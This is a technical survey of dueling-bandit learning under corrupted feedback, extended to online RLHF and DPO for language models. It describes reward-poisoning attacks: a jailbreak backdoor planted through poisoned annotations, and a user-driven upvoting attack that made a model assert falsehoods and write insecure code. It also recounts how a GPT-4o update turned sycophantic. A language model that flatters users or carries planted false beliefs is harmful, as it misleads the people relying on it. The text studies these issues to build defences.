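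The number of false results an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the square of the target's apparent advantage over its rivals. Suppose there are ten arms and 500,000 rounds, and the target truly wins 5% of its duels with each rival but the attacker makes it appear to win 95%. With RUCB's constant α at 0.6 and a 1% chance of failure allowed per rival, the bound is about 800 false results, or 0.16% of the rounds.

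Lyu and colleagues tested the attack in simulations with ten arms, 500,000 rounds and α = 0.6. The attacker targeted the weakest arm, raising its chance of beating the best arm from 5% to 95%. They count 1 unit of regret for each chosen arm that isn't the Condorcet winner, so a round can add at most 2. Regret stayed near zero without the attack but grew by about 2 per round under it, which means that RUCB almost always played two wrong arms. The number of false results grew like K log T, as the theorem predicts. It also rose with α, because a larger α makes RUCB explore more, which gives the attacker more duels to falsify.

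### The defence and its fine print

Their defence, Attack-Aware RUCB (AA-RUCB), changes one line of RUCB. Given an upper bound A on the number of false results, it adds αA√(ln t)/(K²n) to RUCB's optimistic estimate for each pair, where n is the number of duels between the two arms. It is the same as RUCB when A = 0. The stated regret is of order K² log T + A√(log T).

Lyu and colleagues argue that the learner must know A because no learner can separate noise from unlimited manipulation, but this implies only that a limit must exist, not that the learner must know it. The learner needs to know A here because RUCB's low regret under honest feedback leaves it open to a few hundred false results, as either He and colleagues' result or the two-arm calculation above shows.

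The paper also calls the K² log T term optimal, although the 2014 version of RUCB has a bound of order K log T.

A more serious problem is that the added margin is too small. If A results are false, they can shift a pair's share of wins by A/n, so the margin has to be at least that large. AA-RUCB's margin is only α√(ln t)/K² times that size, which is too small until t reaches e^(K⁴/α²). With ten arms and α = 0.6, that takes about e^27,778 rounds, while a run of 500,000 rounds is about e^13. Even with two arms, the guarantee starts only after about 2 × 10¹⁹ rounds.

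This is also why the corruption term, A√(ln T), seems not to depend on the number of arms, K. The theorem applies only when √(ln T) is at least K²/α, which is 167 for ten arms, so the corruption term is then at least 167A.

Using the full A/n, as Lykouris et al. do for ordinary bandits, would make the margin large enough from the first round. But with A = 7,000 and a gap of 0.1, separating a single pair would take about 140,000 duels, and ten arms form 45 pairs.

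The defence did well in the simulations, which again used ten arms. In runs of 500,000 rounds, Lyu and colleagues tried attack budgets from 5√T to 50√T, or about 3,500 to 35,000 false results. Regret rose with the budget but stayed well below its maximum. With a budget of 10√T, regret grew more slowly than T in runs of 100,000 to 1,000,000 rounds.

These results can't confirm the theorem, because every run was far shorter than it requires. At 500,000 rounds the added margin is only about 2% of A/n, so with a budget of 7,071 it allows for about 154 false results per pair. That may be enough to make an attack designed for plain RUCB run out of budget, since the attacker has to falsify many more duels before RUCB rules out the target's rivals. The paper doesn't test an attacker that adapts to the larger margin, for example by using its whole budget on the few duels that decide whether the best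 arm stays in contention.

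## Human errors that shrink with time (2024–2026)

The attackers in the previous section save their false results for the duels that matter most. Ordinary people usually give wrong answers because they misjudge what they like, and they may judge better with practice. Cheng and colleagues ask whether errors that shrink over time are easier to learn from than deliberate corruption. They find that the best achievable regret grows with T equally fast in both cases, although their algorithm has a better guarantee when errors shrink.

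### A model of people who learn

In their model, the arms are points in a continuous d-dimensional space, such as the vectors a recommender system uses to represent videos. The utility function is strongly concave, which means it has a single peak and falls away from it at least as fast as a quadratic curve. For example, the utility θa − a²/2 peaks at a = θ, and at distance x from the peak it is x²/2 below its maximum.

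When a person compares two points in round t, an error shifts the utility difference between them by at most t^(ρ−1), up to a constant factor, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. A smaller ρ means faster improvement:

| ρ | Largest error in round 100 | Round 10,000 | Round 1,000,000 | Largest total over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 2,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 | 42,000 |
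| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The total error is of order T^ρ. The limit on the error in each round shrinks over time, but within that limit the error can depend on the two points being compared and on everything that happened before, which makes this a strong adversary.

Cheng and colleagues base the model on behavioral studies in which people refine their preferences as they use a system. The model suits a single long-term user. If every comparison came from a new person, nobody would get the practice that makes the errors shrink.

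### Why shrinking errors don't lower the limit

Cheng et al. state that regret must be of order d·max(√T, T^ρ), even if the learner knows ρ. If ρ is at most 1/2, errors don't change the order of regret, because learning from honest comparisons already leads to regret of order d√T. For larger ρ, the limit is proportional to the total error. The limits for arbitrary corruption have the same form, including the d√T + dC that Di et al. and Oh give for linear rewards.

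A one-dimensional version of the proof shows why a shrinking error is no easier to handle. The arms are the points between −β and β, and the utility of a is θa − a²/2, where θ is either β or −β, so the best arm is one of the two ends. In a duel between a and a′, only the term θ(a − a′) depends on which end is best. An error that cancels this term makes the results useless for identifying the best end, and it never needs to be larger than 2β².

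If 2β² = T^(ρ−1), the limit on the error in the last round, the person can make this error in every round. Any point the learner plays has a loss of at least β²/2, averaged over the two possible values of θ. With a linear link of slope 1/2, the two points played in each round add at least T^(ρ−1)/4 to the regret, or T^ρ/4 over the run.

With T = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.75, the error never exceeds 0.032 and changes the probability of winning by at most 1.6 percentage points. Regret is still at least 7,900 for one of the two values of θ.

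The error in this example stays constant at the level that the limit reaches in the last round, yet it still adds up to T^ρ. The larger errors that the model allows early in the run would increase the total by only a constant factor.

The factor of d in front of T^ρ is less well supported. The proof gives each of the d coordinates of θ an unknown sign, but its error hides only one sign at a time. Hiding all of them takes an error d times as large. Keeping that error within its limit requires β² to be d times smaller, which cancels the factor of d and leaves a lower bound on regret of order T^ρ. The same problem affects the paper's version for linear utilities, which otherwise settles how regret must grow with T in a problem that Yao and colleagues left open in 2022.

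Di and colleagues get their factor of d differently. Their adversary makes outcomes completely random only in duels that include the one good arm, which a person whose error is capped at a small amount in every round cannot do. Cheng and colleagues write only that their result "hints" that imperfect people are no easier to learn from than attackers. They are cautious because earlier limits concern separate arms or linear utilities and don't carry over to strictly concave ones.

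### RoSMID

RCDB estimates d weights and then scores every pair of arms. Neither step works here, because the utility can be any strongly concave function and there are infinitely many points. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, Robustified Stochastic Mirror Descent for Imperfect Dueling (RoSMID), instead estimates which way is uphill and moves the current point a little in that direction. In each round it does the following:

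1. Pick a random direction and choose a second point, the probe, a short distance away.
2. Play the current point against the probe.
3. If the current point wins, set the gradient estimate to d times the direction, divided by the distance. If the probe wins, set it to zero.
4. Move the current point in the opposite direction to the estimate, by an amount proportional to the learning rate η.

The printed pseudocode reverses the sign in step 3, which would make the learner move away from winning probes. The proof uses the version given here. A barrier function, which rises steeply near the edge of the allowed region, keeps both points inside it.

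Suppose utility in one dimension rises to the right with slope 1, the link is logistic and the probe is 0.1 away. The current point beats a probe on its right 47.5% of the time and one on its left 52.5% of the time. When the current point wins, the estimate is 10 or −10. Over all rounds the estimates average −0.25, so the learner drifts to the right.

An error of 0.1 in favor of the left makes both duels coin flips, and the drift stops. If the probe is only 0.01 away, an error of 0.01 is enough. The distance to RoSMID's probes shrinks over the run, on the order of 1/√(ηt), so an error of a given size does more harm later. Errors that shrink with time partly offset this.

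The learning rate is

η = √(log T)/(d·T^max(0.5, ρ)).

With d = 5 and T = 100,000, the learning rate η is about 0.0021 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.00012 for ρ = 0.75, or 18 times slower. The slower rate also keeps the probes about four times as far away, so the same error distorts the estimate less. If ρ is at most 1/2, the algorithm learns at the same rate as Kumagai's 2017 method for honest comparisons, on which it builds.

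When the learner knows ρ, RoSMID's regret is at most of order d·max(√T, T^ρ), up to logarithmic factors. Each round takes on the order of d³ operations, which is 125,000 for d = 50, compared with 2.5 billion for RCDB with 50 features and 1,000 arms. However, RoSMID must be able to play any point in the region, and its model has no context, so it cannot choose from a different list of answers for each request.

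### Splitting the regret and refining the bound

The proof splits regret into two parts. The first, decision error, is the regret the learner would incur even with correct feedback, and it is of order log T/η + d²ηT. A small η makes the log T/η term large because the learner moves slowly and uses distant probes, while a large η makes the learner react too strongly to noise.

The second part is feedback error, which in each round is the distortion of the gradient estimate multiplied by the distance between the current point and the best one. Under strong concavity, that distance is at most a constant times the square root of the gap in utility between the two points, so a wrong answer matters less once the learner is near the best point.

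This makes the argument circular, because the bound on regret now depends on the regret. Cheng and colleagues start with a crude bound, put it into the formula to get a better one, and repeat. Each round turns a bound of order T^(ρ+x) into one of order T^(ρ+x/2).

For ρ = 0.6, the exponent of T starts at 1, from the trivial bound T, falls to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65 with successive repetitions, and approaches 0.6. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls from 1,000,000 to about 63,000, 15,800 and 7,900, and approaches 4,000. The repetition is only in the proof, and the algorithm runs once.

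Only this last stage uses the limit on the error in each round. If a total error of T^ρ can fall anywhere in the run, it can all come late, when the probes are close together. The proof then gives T^((1+2ρ)/3) at best, even with the learning rate tuned to a known ρ. For ρ = 0.6 and T = 1,000,000, this is about T^0.73, or 25,000 instead of 4,000. Errors that shrink are easier to handle in RoSMID's analysis, but the lower bounds don't show that they are easier in principle. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can achieve d√T + d·T^ρ when the errors can come at any time.

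### Paying for tolerance when ρ is unknown

When ρ is unknown, RoSMID's learning rate can't depend on it. Suppose the rate shrinks like T^(−s), with s between 1/2 and 1. Without errors, regret is at most of order T^s, and Cheng and colleagues prove that it reaches that order on some problem. A total error of T^ρ adds terms of order T^((1−s)/2+ρ) and T^ρ, so regret stays below order T if ρ is less than (1+s)/2.

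They prove a similar trade-off for dueling bandit gradient descent, which Yue and Joachims introduced in 2009. The algorithm compares the current point with a probe at a fixed distance δ and moves toward the probe if the probe wins. Utility must be concave but need not be strongly concave. Probing adds regret proportional to δ, while the harm from errors is proportional to 1/δ. If δ is of order T^(s−1), with s at least 3/4, regret without errors is of order T^s, and errors add a term of order T^(1−s+ρ).

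The table shows the orders for a total error of T^0.6 that can come at any time, leaving out d and logarithms:

| Algorithm | s | Honest regret | Regret with total error T^0.6 | Regret stays below order T if the error is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoSMID | 0.5 | T^0.5 | T^0.85 | T^0.75 |
| RoSMID | 0.7 | T^0.7 | T^0.75 | T^0.85 |
| RoSMID | 0.9 | T^0.9 | T^0.9 | T^0.95 |
| Gradient descent | 0.75 | T^0.75 | T^0.85 | T^0.75 |
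| Gradient descent | 0.9 | T^0.9 | T^0.9 | T^0.9 |

For one million rounds, raising RoSMID's s from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the regret bound with errors from about 126,000 to 32,000 but raises the bound without errors from 1,000 to 15,800. At s = 0.9 the bound without errors is 251,000, so extra caution adds a lot to the regret bound when the errors are moderate.

The trade-off arises for a reason similar to the one behind the impossibility result for linear rewards, where a learner that does well on honest feedback rarely tests the alternatives. Cheng and colleagues prove their version for ordinary rewards, using points (a₁, a₂) with a₁, a₂ ≥ 0 and a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. In the first problem, utility is a₁ − (a₁² + a₂²)/2 and the best point is (1, 0). In the second, utility is larger by a₂ and the best point is (1/2, 1/2). To make the second problem look like the first, the adversary has to subtract a₂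 from the reward in every round.

In the first problem, the learner loses at least a₂² whenever it picks a point with second coordinate a₂. If its honest regret is R, the values of a₂² sum to at most R, so the values of a₂ sum to at most √(RT). With R = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, a total error of about 31,600 is enough to hide the difference between the two problems for the whole run. The learner then loses at least 218,000 in the second problem.

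The adversary needs more corruption here than in the two-arm problem, where about 4R false results were enough. Near a smooth peak, the learner can try slightly different actions with very little added regret, and each trial reveals information that the adversary must hide. This is why RoSMID can have regret of order √T when feedback is honest and still tolerate an unknown amount of corruption up to nearly T^0.75, while the threshold for linear rewards was √T. However, the two thresholds measure corruption differently.

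### Simulations

Cheng and colleagues tested the algorithms with d = 5 and T = 100,000, averaging the regret over five runs. The points formed a ball of radius 10, the link was logistic, and utility was θ·a − |a|²/2, where θ was a random point on the ball's surface. To estimate the exponent of T in the regret, they plotted regret against the round number on logarithmic scales and measured the slope of a line fitted to the last 1% of the run.

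When RoSMID knew ρ, the slope was below ρ for every tested value of at least 0.5 and below 1. In a second test, the learners did not know ρ, which was 0.5, 0.6 or 0.75. RoSMID with s = 0.5 had the lowest regret, and Sparring did about as well despite having no proven bound. Sparring and Doubler both chose their points with ordinary bandit gradient descent. Doubler did worst, possibly because its guarantee requires a linear link. Dueling bandit gradient descent, with s = 0.75, also had slopes below 1.

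In further runs with settings meant to tolerate errors up to T^0.95, both RoSMID and dueling bandit gradient descent kept their slopes below 1 even at ρ = 0.95. Settings meant for T^0.9 gave both algorithms smaller slopes at ρ = 0.5, but their regret became linear at ρ = 0.95.

A slope fitted to the last 1,000 rounds is weak evidence of how regret grows over long runs. Suppose a learner loses 1 per round for 10,000 rounds and then gets stuck at a point that loses 0.05 per round. At round 100,000 its total regret is 14,500 and the fitted slope is about 0.34, but its regret will keep growing linearly. The tests with unknown ρ also used errors that shrank over time, so they don't show what happens when large errors come late.

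The simulations also cannot confirm the size of the bound. Utility ranges from 50 at the best point to −150 on the opposite side of the ball, so κ, the smallest slope of the logistic link, is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The constant in RoSMID's bound is larger than 1/κ, which is about 10⁸⁷. The theorem's required settings also depend on κ and would barely let the learner move, so the simulated version must have used different ones.

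### Honest comparisons with changing utilities

The method of Lu and colleagues also works in a continuous space, with uncorrupted comparisons and a utility that can change in every round. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is T^(3/4) for concave utilities, T^(2/3) for those that are also either smooth or strongly concave, and √T for those that are both. For a fixed utility, dueling bandit gradient descent already achieved T^(3/4) and Kumagai's method √T, so the improvements are the T^(2/3) rate and allowing the utility to change.

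The paper's theorem covers one kind of human error, although the paper does not treat corruption. Suppose the utility a person perceives in each round is smooth and strongly concave, differs from the true utility by at most t^(ρ−1) at every point, and does not depend on the learner's choices. Lu and colleagues' √T bound then applies to the perceived utilities, and measuring regret with the true utility instead adds at most twice the total error. Regret is of order √T + T^ρ, and the learner doesn't need to know ρ.

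This is consistent with the trade-off, in which the adversary can make a large error at one point and the error counts toward the total corruption only when the learner plays there. It also leaves out people whose mistakes depend on which two options they see together. No single utility function can describe those mistakes.

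## Preference fine-tuning of language models on live feedback (2023–2026)

When a chatbot shows a user two answers and asks which is better, the comparison is a duel. The prompt is the context, the two answers are the arms, and the user's choice is the result, which practitioners call a label. Online preference fine-tuning updates a language model on human comparisons of its own current outputs while more comparisons are still coming in. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgments.

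Regret, as Di and colleagues define it, also applies to fine-tuning on live feedback. If the best answer to a prompt has a reward of 1.0 and the user sees answers with rewards of 0.7 and 0.4, the round adds 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 to regret.

A bandit learner picks its arms from a list, but nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt. A language model instead assigns a probability to each answer. The system draws two answers at random according to these probabilities, and training changes the probabilities.

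### One training loop

*General Exploratory Bonus* credits loops of this kind with part of the success of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models. (*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) is the full title.) A version with a proven bound, called VPO, appears in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a prompt, sample two answers from the current model, ask a person which is better, and add the label to the record.
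2. Fit a reward model, a function that scores any answer to any prompt, to all the labels so far.
3. Update the language model to maximize the average score of its answers, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

The reference model is usually the language model as it was before preference training. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence between the two models' answer distributions. With this penalty, the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers were equally likely at first, differ in reward by 0.5, and β is 0.5, the better one becomes e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other.

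Inverting the formula gives the reward in terms of how far the model's probabilities have moved. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to train the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two approaches lead to the same model.

With honest labels and rewards that are linear in known features, VPO's regret is of order √T. The theory relies on deliberate optimism in step 2, which *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains as a bonus for reward functions under which the best possible model would score highly. The fit then overrates answers it has little data on, so the language model tries them. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025)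 proves the same √T rate for a related method. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) proves it for tasks with several steps, without assuming linear rewards. Its analysis also supports drawing one of the two options from an older version of the model, because this balances trying new options against using what the model has already learned.

None of these results allows for false labels.

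### A fixed share of false labels

RCDB, the uncertainty-weighted algorithm of Di and colleagues, allows for false labels, and its regret bound of (d√T + dC)/κ gives a first estimate of the damage they do. The two terms are equal when C, the number of false labels, is √T. With T = 100,000 labels, √T is about 316, so the false-label term is the larger one once more than roughly 0.3% of the labels are false.

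A developer is more likely to face a steady share ε of bad labels than a fixed number. Then C = εT, and dividing the bound by T gives the average regret per round:

(d/√T + dε)/κ

The first part of the bound goes to zero as labels accumulate. The second does not depend on T, so the bound levels off at dε/κ. For d = 10, ε = 1% and κ = 0.1, this is 10 × 0.01/0.1 = 1.0 per round.

| Labels | Bound per round, all labels honest | Bound per round, 1% false |
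|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.03 | 1.03 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. With a logistic link and κ = 0.1, reward differences can reach about 2.06, so one round can add at most about 4.1 to regret. Two answers from the middle of the reward range add about 2.1 if the best answer is at the top, which is roughly twice a floor of 1.0. Going from a hundred thousand labels to ten million barely helps, while halving the share of false labels halves the floor.

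The lower bound has the same form, so for some link functions no algorithm can improve on this order, though this may not hold for the logistic link that most RLHF work uses. RCDB reaches the bound only if C is known or the threshold C̄ is a good estimate of C.

### Where the bound is too optimistic

Real rewards are not weighted sums of known features. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 60% of the time, but the best linear fit gives 58%. The learner would see the same results if the fit were exactly right and someone changed 2% of the outcomes from losses to wins. An average misfit of two percentage points therefore acts like another 2% of false labels, which would raise the floor in the example from 1.0 to 3.0. The bound would still cover only regret on the fitted rewards, not on the true ones.

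RCDB also chooses pairs based on how uncertain its estimates of them are. Most training loops instead sample both answers from the current model and rely on chance for variety, which *General Exploratory Bonus* describes as the usual practice. RCDB's bound doesn't apply to these loops because they ignore uncertainty.

Exploration may matter little when labels are uncorrupted. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a learner can learn efficiently by sampling from its current best model, in both online and offline training. A plausible reason is that the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps any answer's probability from falling to zero. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the penalty has weight β, each answer keeps at least e^(−R/β) of its probability under the reference model. For R = 1, this minimum is 14% at β = 0.5 but about two billionths at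 β = 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues use in their experiments.

Suppose false labels lead the reward model to rate the best answer 0.5 below a rival that was equally likely at first. With β = 0.05, the updated model produces the best answer once for every 22,000 times it produces the rival. Honest users then almost never see the best answer, so they have little chance to correct its score. Interleaved Filter has the same weakness because it never replays an arm it has dropped.

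The theory has the model learn after every label, while developers train in batches. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* states that collecting k pairs per update divides the regret bound by √k, which implies that batching alone adds little regret. For 100,000 labels in batches of 1,000, the bound is √(100/1,000), or about 0.32 summed over the 100 updates. Each update serves 1,000 users, so the total is about 316, the same as √T for T labels learned one at a time. But this can't hold for the first batch, because those 1,000 users all get answers from a model that hasn't learned from any feedback yet. If each loses 1 on average, the first batch alone adds 1,000. In practice the batches can be much larger. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and if a fifth of all labels arrive before the first update, a fifth of all users get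 answers from a model not yet trained on feedback, whatever the algorithm does.

The theory also assumes one true preference, but users disagree, and their disagreement can leave no best answer. For example, a third of users might rank three answers 1, 2, 3, another third 2, 3, 1, and the rest 3, 1, 2. Answer 1 then beats answer 2 two thirds of the time, and 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1 equally often. No reward function produces such a cycle.

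Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, assume a single ideal preference from which M sources, such as different annotators or automated judges, may deviate. In each of K rounds, all M sources label the same comparison. Each source's probability of preferring an option may differ from the ideal probability by a total of at most ω over the run. Their algorithm has regret of order √(K/M) + ω, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a lower bound of the same order.

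With K = 100,000 and five annotators, √(K/M) is about 141. If each annotator is off by one percentage point per comparison, ω is 1,000. Going from one annotator to five then lowers the bound from about 1,316 to 1,141, so paying for extra annotators helps very little. Pooling all labels as if they were unbiased can be worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which it leads to regret of order ω√K or K, whichever is smaller. In this example, that is the maximum, 100,000.

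The most serious failure is that real errors tend to favor the same kind of answer. If users prefer flattering answers a little too often, they do so in every batch. Suppose a flattering answer should win 45% of its duels with a plain one but wins 55%. On average, 10,000 of every 100,000 such duels then have false labels. As in the two-arm attack on early algorithms, an algorithm can't detect the problem from the labels alone.

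### Where the bound is too pessimistic

For a real language model, the number of features d would be large, since the last layer of a model with 7 billion parameters typically has 4,096 numbers per position. With d = 4,096 and the other values as before, the bound at 100,000 labels is about 540 per round, although the true maximum is 4.1. One term of the bound would drop below that maximum only with about 100 million honest labels, and the other only with fewer than about ten false labels per 100,000. But the bound accounts for every direction in which answers might differ. If people's preferences depend mainly on a handful of qualities, and the answers they compare differ mainly in those, the learner has far less to learn.

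The factor 1/κ is also a worst case, because two samples from the same well-trained model usually have similar rewards, and the logistic link is steep there. Several groups have removed the resulting exponential factor for uncorrupted labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a different rule for sampling pairs, and its regret bound grows only polynomially in every parameter. Other work, described in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), measures regret in win probabilities instead of rewards. These results don't help much against a strong adversary, who can reserve false labels for duels where one response has a much higher reward than the other.

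Careless mistakes do much less harm than one would expect from the count C. If 20% of users click the wrong button at random, C is 20,000 for 100,000 labels, and the floor in the example would be 20 per round, five times the possible maximum. But random flips only shrink the gaps, as in the tests of Versatile-DB, so the learner reaches the same result with about 2.8 times as many labels.

Some early evidence also suggested that training itself weakens attacks. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) tested false annotations that planted a secret trigger phrase meant to unlock harmful answers to any prompt. Corrupting 0.5% of the annotations was enough to mislead the reward model, but the attacker had to corrupt a much larger and probably impractical share for the trigger to survive the later training of the language model.

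### An attack on a learner that asks as it goes

Direct experiments on online learning with hostile labels are rare. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports one, but it uses an 11 × 11 grid instead of a language model. An agent starts in the middle of the grid and takes five steps per episode. Moving right has the highest average reward, 0.8, and moving down the lowest, 0.2, but the agent never sees these rewards and learns only from comparisons.

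It uses P2R, an existing method that converts comparisons into rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. P2R keeps all the reward functions that fit the comparison results so far. If these functions give a move nearly the same reward, P2R uses their estimate. Otherwise, it collects m comparisons between that move and a fixed baseline, here moving down from the centre, and converts the share of wins into a reward.

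The attacker intercepts the comparison results to make the agent move down everywhere. It leaves comparisons of downward moves alone and replaces the result for any other move with a random one, drawn with the win probability the move would have if its reward were zero. Moving right should beat the baseline about 65% of the time, but under attack it wins about 45%. The agent learned to move down. The number of moves the attacker had to act on grew more slowly than the length of the run, because P2R stops requesting comparisons once its uncertainty is low. RUCB and RMED could be defeated with little corruption for the same reason.

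The defence, R-P2R, assumes that the attacker can flip at most C of the m answers about any one move, and that the learner knows C. It raises each share of wins by a fraction C/(C + m) of its distance from 1, to encourage the agent to try moves that may have lost unfairly. In the test, R-P2R under attack and plain P2R without an attack both chose the best move in 97.72% of 25 million cases (24,429,701 and 24,429,805 respectively).

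The result is weaker than it looks because the attacker could change so few answers. By the paper's formulas, m is about 8 trillion comparisons per move and C is about 1.4 million, so the attacker could flip only one answer in 5.7 million. That can shift the share of wins by at most one standard error of the honest noise. Plain P2R would very probably have survived the same attack, but the paper does not report that comparison. The first attack, which succeeded, had no such limit.

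The theorem is similar. It requires m to be at least 32C√d/(κε₀), where d here measures the complexity of the reward functions and ε₀ is the precision the learner needs. With the experiment's values, the attacker may flip at most one answer in 1.6 million. Most of the protection comes from asking so many questions that the false answers have little effect, and a developer who pays for each label or gets one vote per answer cannot do this.

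### False labels in direct preference optimization

Chen and colleagues study a loop closer to practice. In each round, their online version of DPO compares an answer from the current model with one from the reference model. A corrupted label is one drawn from the wrong odds, because some shift ξ has been added to the reward difference. Their bound on the final model's shortfall is of order

e^R · √(G·(S + log T)/T),

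leaving out logarithmic factors and the size of the reward class. S is the total size of the shifts, R is the range of rewards, and G measures how well a single model can cover the answers that all the others might give. If a fixed share of labels is corrupt, S grows like T and the bound levels off, as RCDB's does. But it levels off at the square root of the share. Cutting the false labels to a quarter halves this floor, whereas it would divide RCDB's by four.

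The algorithm also tries to correct for corruption by estimating a shift for each label and penalizing that shift with weight λ. This caps each label's influence at λ, and the cap applies when the model gives the reported winner a probability below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.7, a label to which the model gave a 5% probability has an influence of 0.7 instead of 0.95.

However, the theorem requires λ to be at least σ(R). No reward function in the class gives a reported winner a probability below 1 − σ(R), so for any such λ the estimated shifts are zero and the correction never acts. The theorem therefore bounds the shortfall of an optimistic loop that makes no correction for false labels. The constants are also large. With R = 1, 100,000 honest labels and the smallest possible G, the bound exceeds 30, although the shortfall can't be more than 2.

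*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies DPO on a fixed set of labels, for models whose log-probabilities are linear in known features. Flipping a label changes the training gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the model's current state. For a given pair of answers, a false label therefore changes the gradient as much late in an online loop as it does early on. The change is large when the answers are very different and close to zero when they are nearly the same. An offline attacker can pick the most damaging labels from the whole dataset, while an online attacker has to take the pairs as they come but can influence which answers the model offers next.

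In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume that at most K labels are false and defend against them by removing the K pairs whose answers differ most, or reducing their weight. How much two answers differ doesn't depend on which one won, so a live system could compute this score before the label arrives. RCDB's weight can also be computed before the label arrives, but RCDB gives more weight to a kind of comparison as evidence about it accumulates, and trimming doesn't. Trimming also discards honest labels, which biases the model even when nobody attacks.

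### What real and simulated users have done

The best-documented failure, which involved no attacker, began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names several changes that may have contributed in combination, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

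A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it isn't a duel, but OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o still closely fits the theory of systematic errors. OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users, who liked it. That test was very unlikely to find the problem, because the ratings used to judge the model had the same bias as the ratings used to train it. The model had low regret on the observed results and high regret on the true ones. The only warning came from expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

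Accurate feedback can also be unbalanced. In a survey of ChatGPT users, *Constraining Participation* (2024) found that people use the feedback buttons mostly to report how well the system performs, and much less often to report harmful or biased answers. A model trained on such ratings gets few labels about harm or bias. None of the labels is false, so C is zero, but the regret bound assumes a label in every round and doesn't account for the missing ones.

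Deliberate attacks need few votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a single ordinary user who can write prompts and rate answers but cannot edit the answers. The user asks the model to flip a coin and reply with a true statement on heads and a false one on tails, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears. In one case the false statement described an invented animal called a wag. The researchers mixed 200 such examples with 1,800 ordinary ratings and retrained Zephyr-7B, an open model.

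After the attack, the model chose the false statement in 51% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%, and in 65% if the attacker had also included the question in the prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. In another test, the attack made the model write insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks.

The number of false votes mattered more than their share. With fake financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to pick the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no poisoning. This also makes sense in the linear model, where ordinary ratings on other subjects provide almost no information about wags or a particular headline. Adding more of them therefore lowers the share of false votes without weakening the attack.

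The attack had limits. In open-ended questions about the invented animal, the model usually went back to its original answer, and it gave the false answer only 16% of the time even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned. Most of the tests used KTO, which trains on up and down votes. With DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, the model chose the false statement in only 11% of multiple-choice questions. That is far below 51% or 65%, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. They also retrained only once, on a finished batch, so the experiment doesn't show whether false answers in a live loop would become more common as the model produced them more often, or less common as honest users voted them down.

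Malicious and biased feedback call for different defences. An attacker supplies few labels, aims them at one subject and chooses when to act, as the strong adversary in the theory does. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* also picks the prompt. Ordinary bias is mild and spread over many users, and its total effect grows in proportion to the number of labels. Capping the influence of each label restrains an attacker but does not correct a bias that many users share.

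Average regret can also stay low despite a successful attack. If one prompt in 10,000 is about wags and the model always answers those prompts wrongly, with the maximum loss of 4.1, average regret rises by 0.0004. A developer could easily meet the (d√T + dC)/κ bound while the model repeats the false claim to everyone who asks about wags.

### Measures that the theory supports

No developer is publicly known to train a deployed language model with a corruption-robust dueling algorithm. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes better tests before release but doesn't mention such a method. Developers could still easily adopt several parts of the theory.

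RCDB limits the weight of comparisons with high uncertainty. Suppose d = 10, κ = 0.1, the learner allows for 1,000 false labels, and an attacker casts 200 votes on a subject that nobody else has rated. With ordinary fitting, the model would estimate that the false answer wins 98% of the time. With the limit, each vote counts about 1% as much as usual, and the estimate is about 67%. Honest votes on new subjects count just as little, so the model learns from them more slowly. A language model has no fixed list of features, so a developer would have to approximate uncertainty, for example from the last layer of the reward model. The weights don't depend on the labels, so the method also works when training in batches.

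Directly reducing C, the number of corrupted comparisons, works as well as any algorithm. In a run of 100,000 comparisons, corruption starts to dominate at 316 false labels. If each account can contribute at most five labels, an attacker needs 64 accounts to produce that many.

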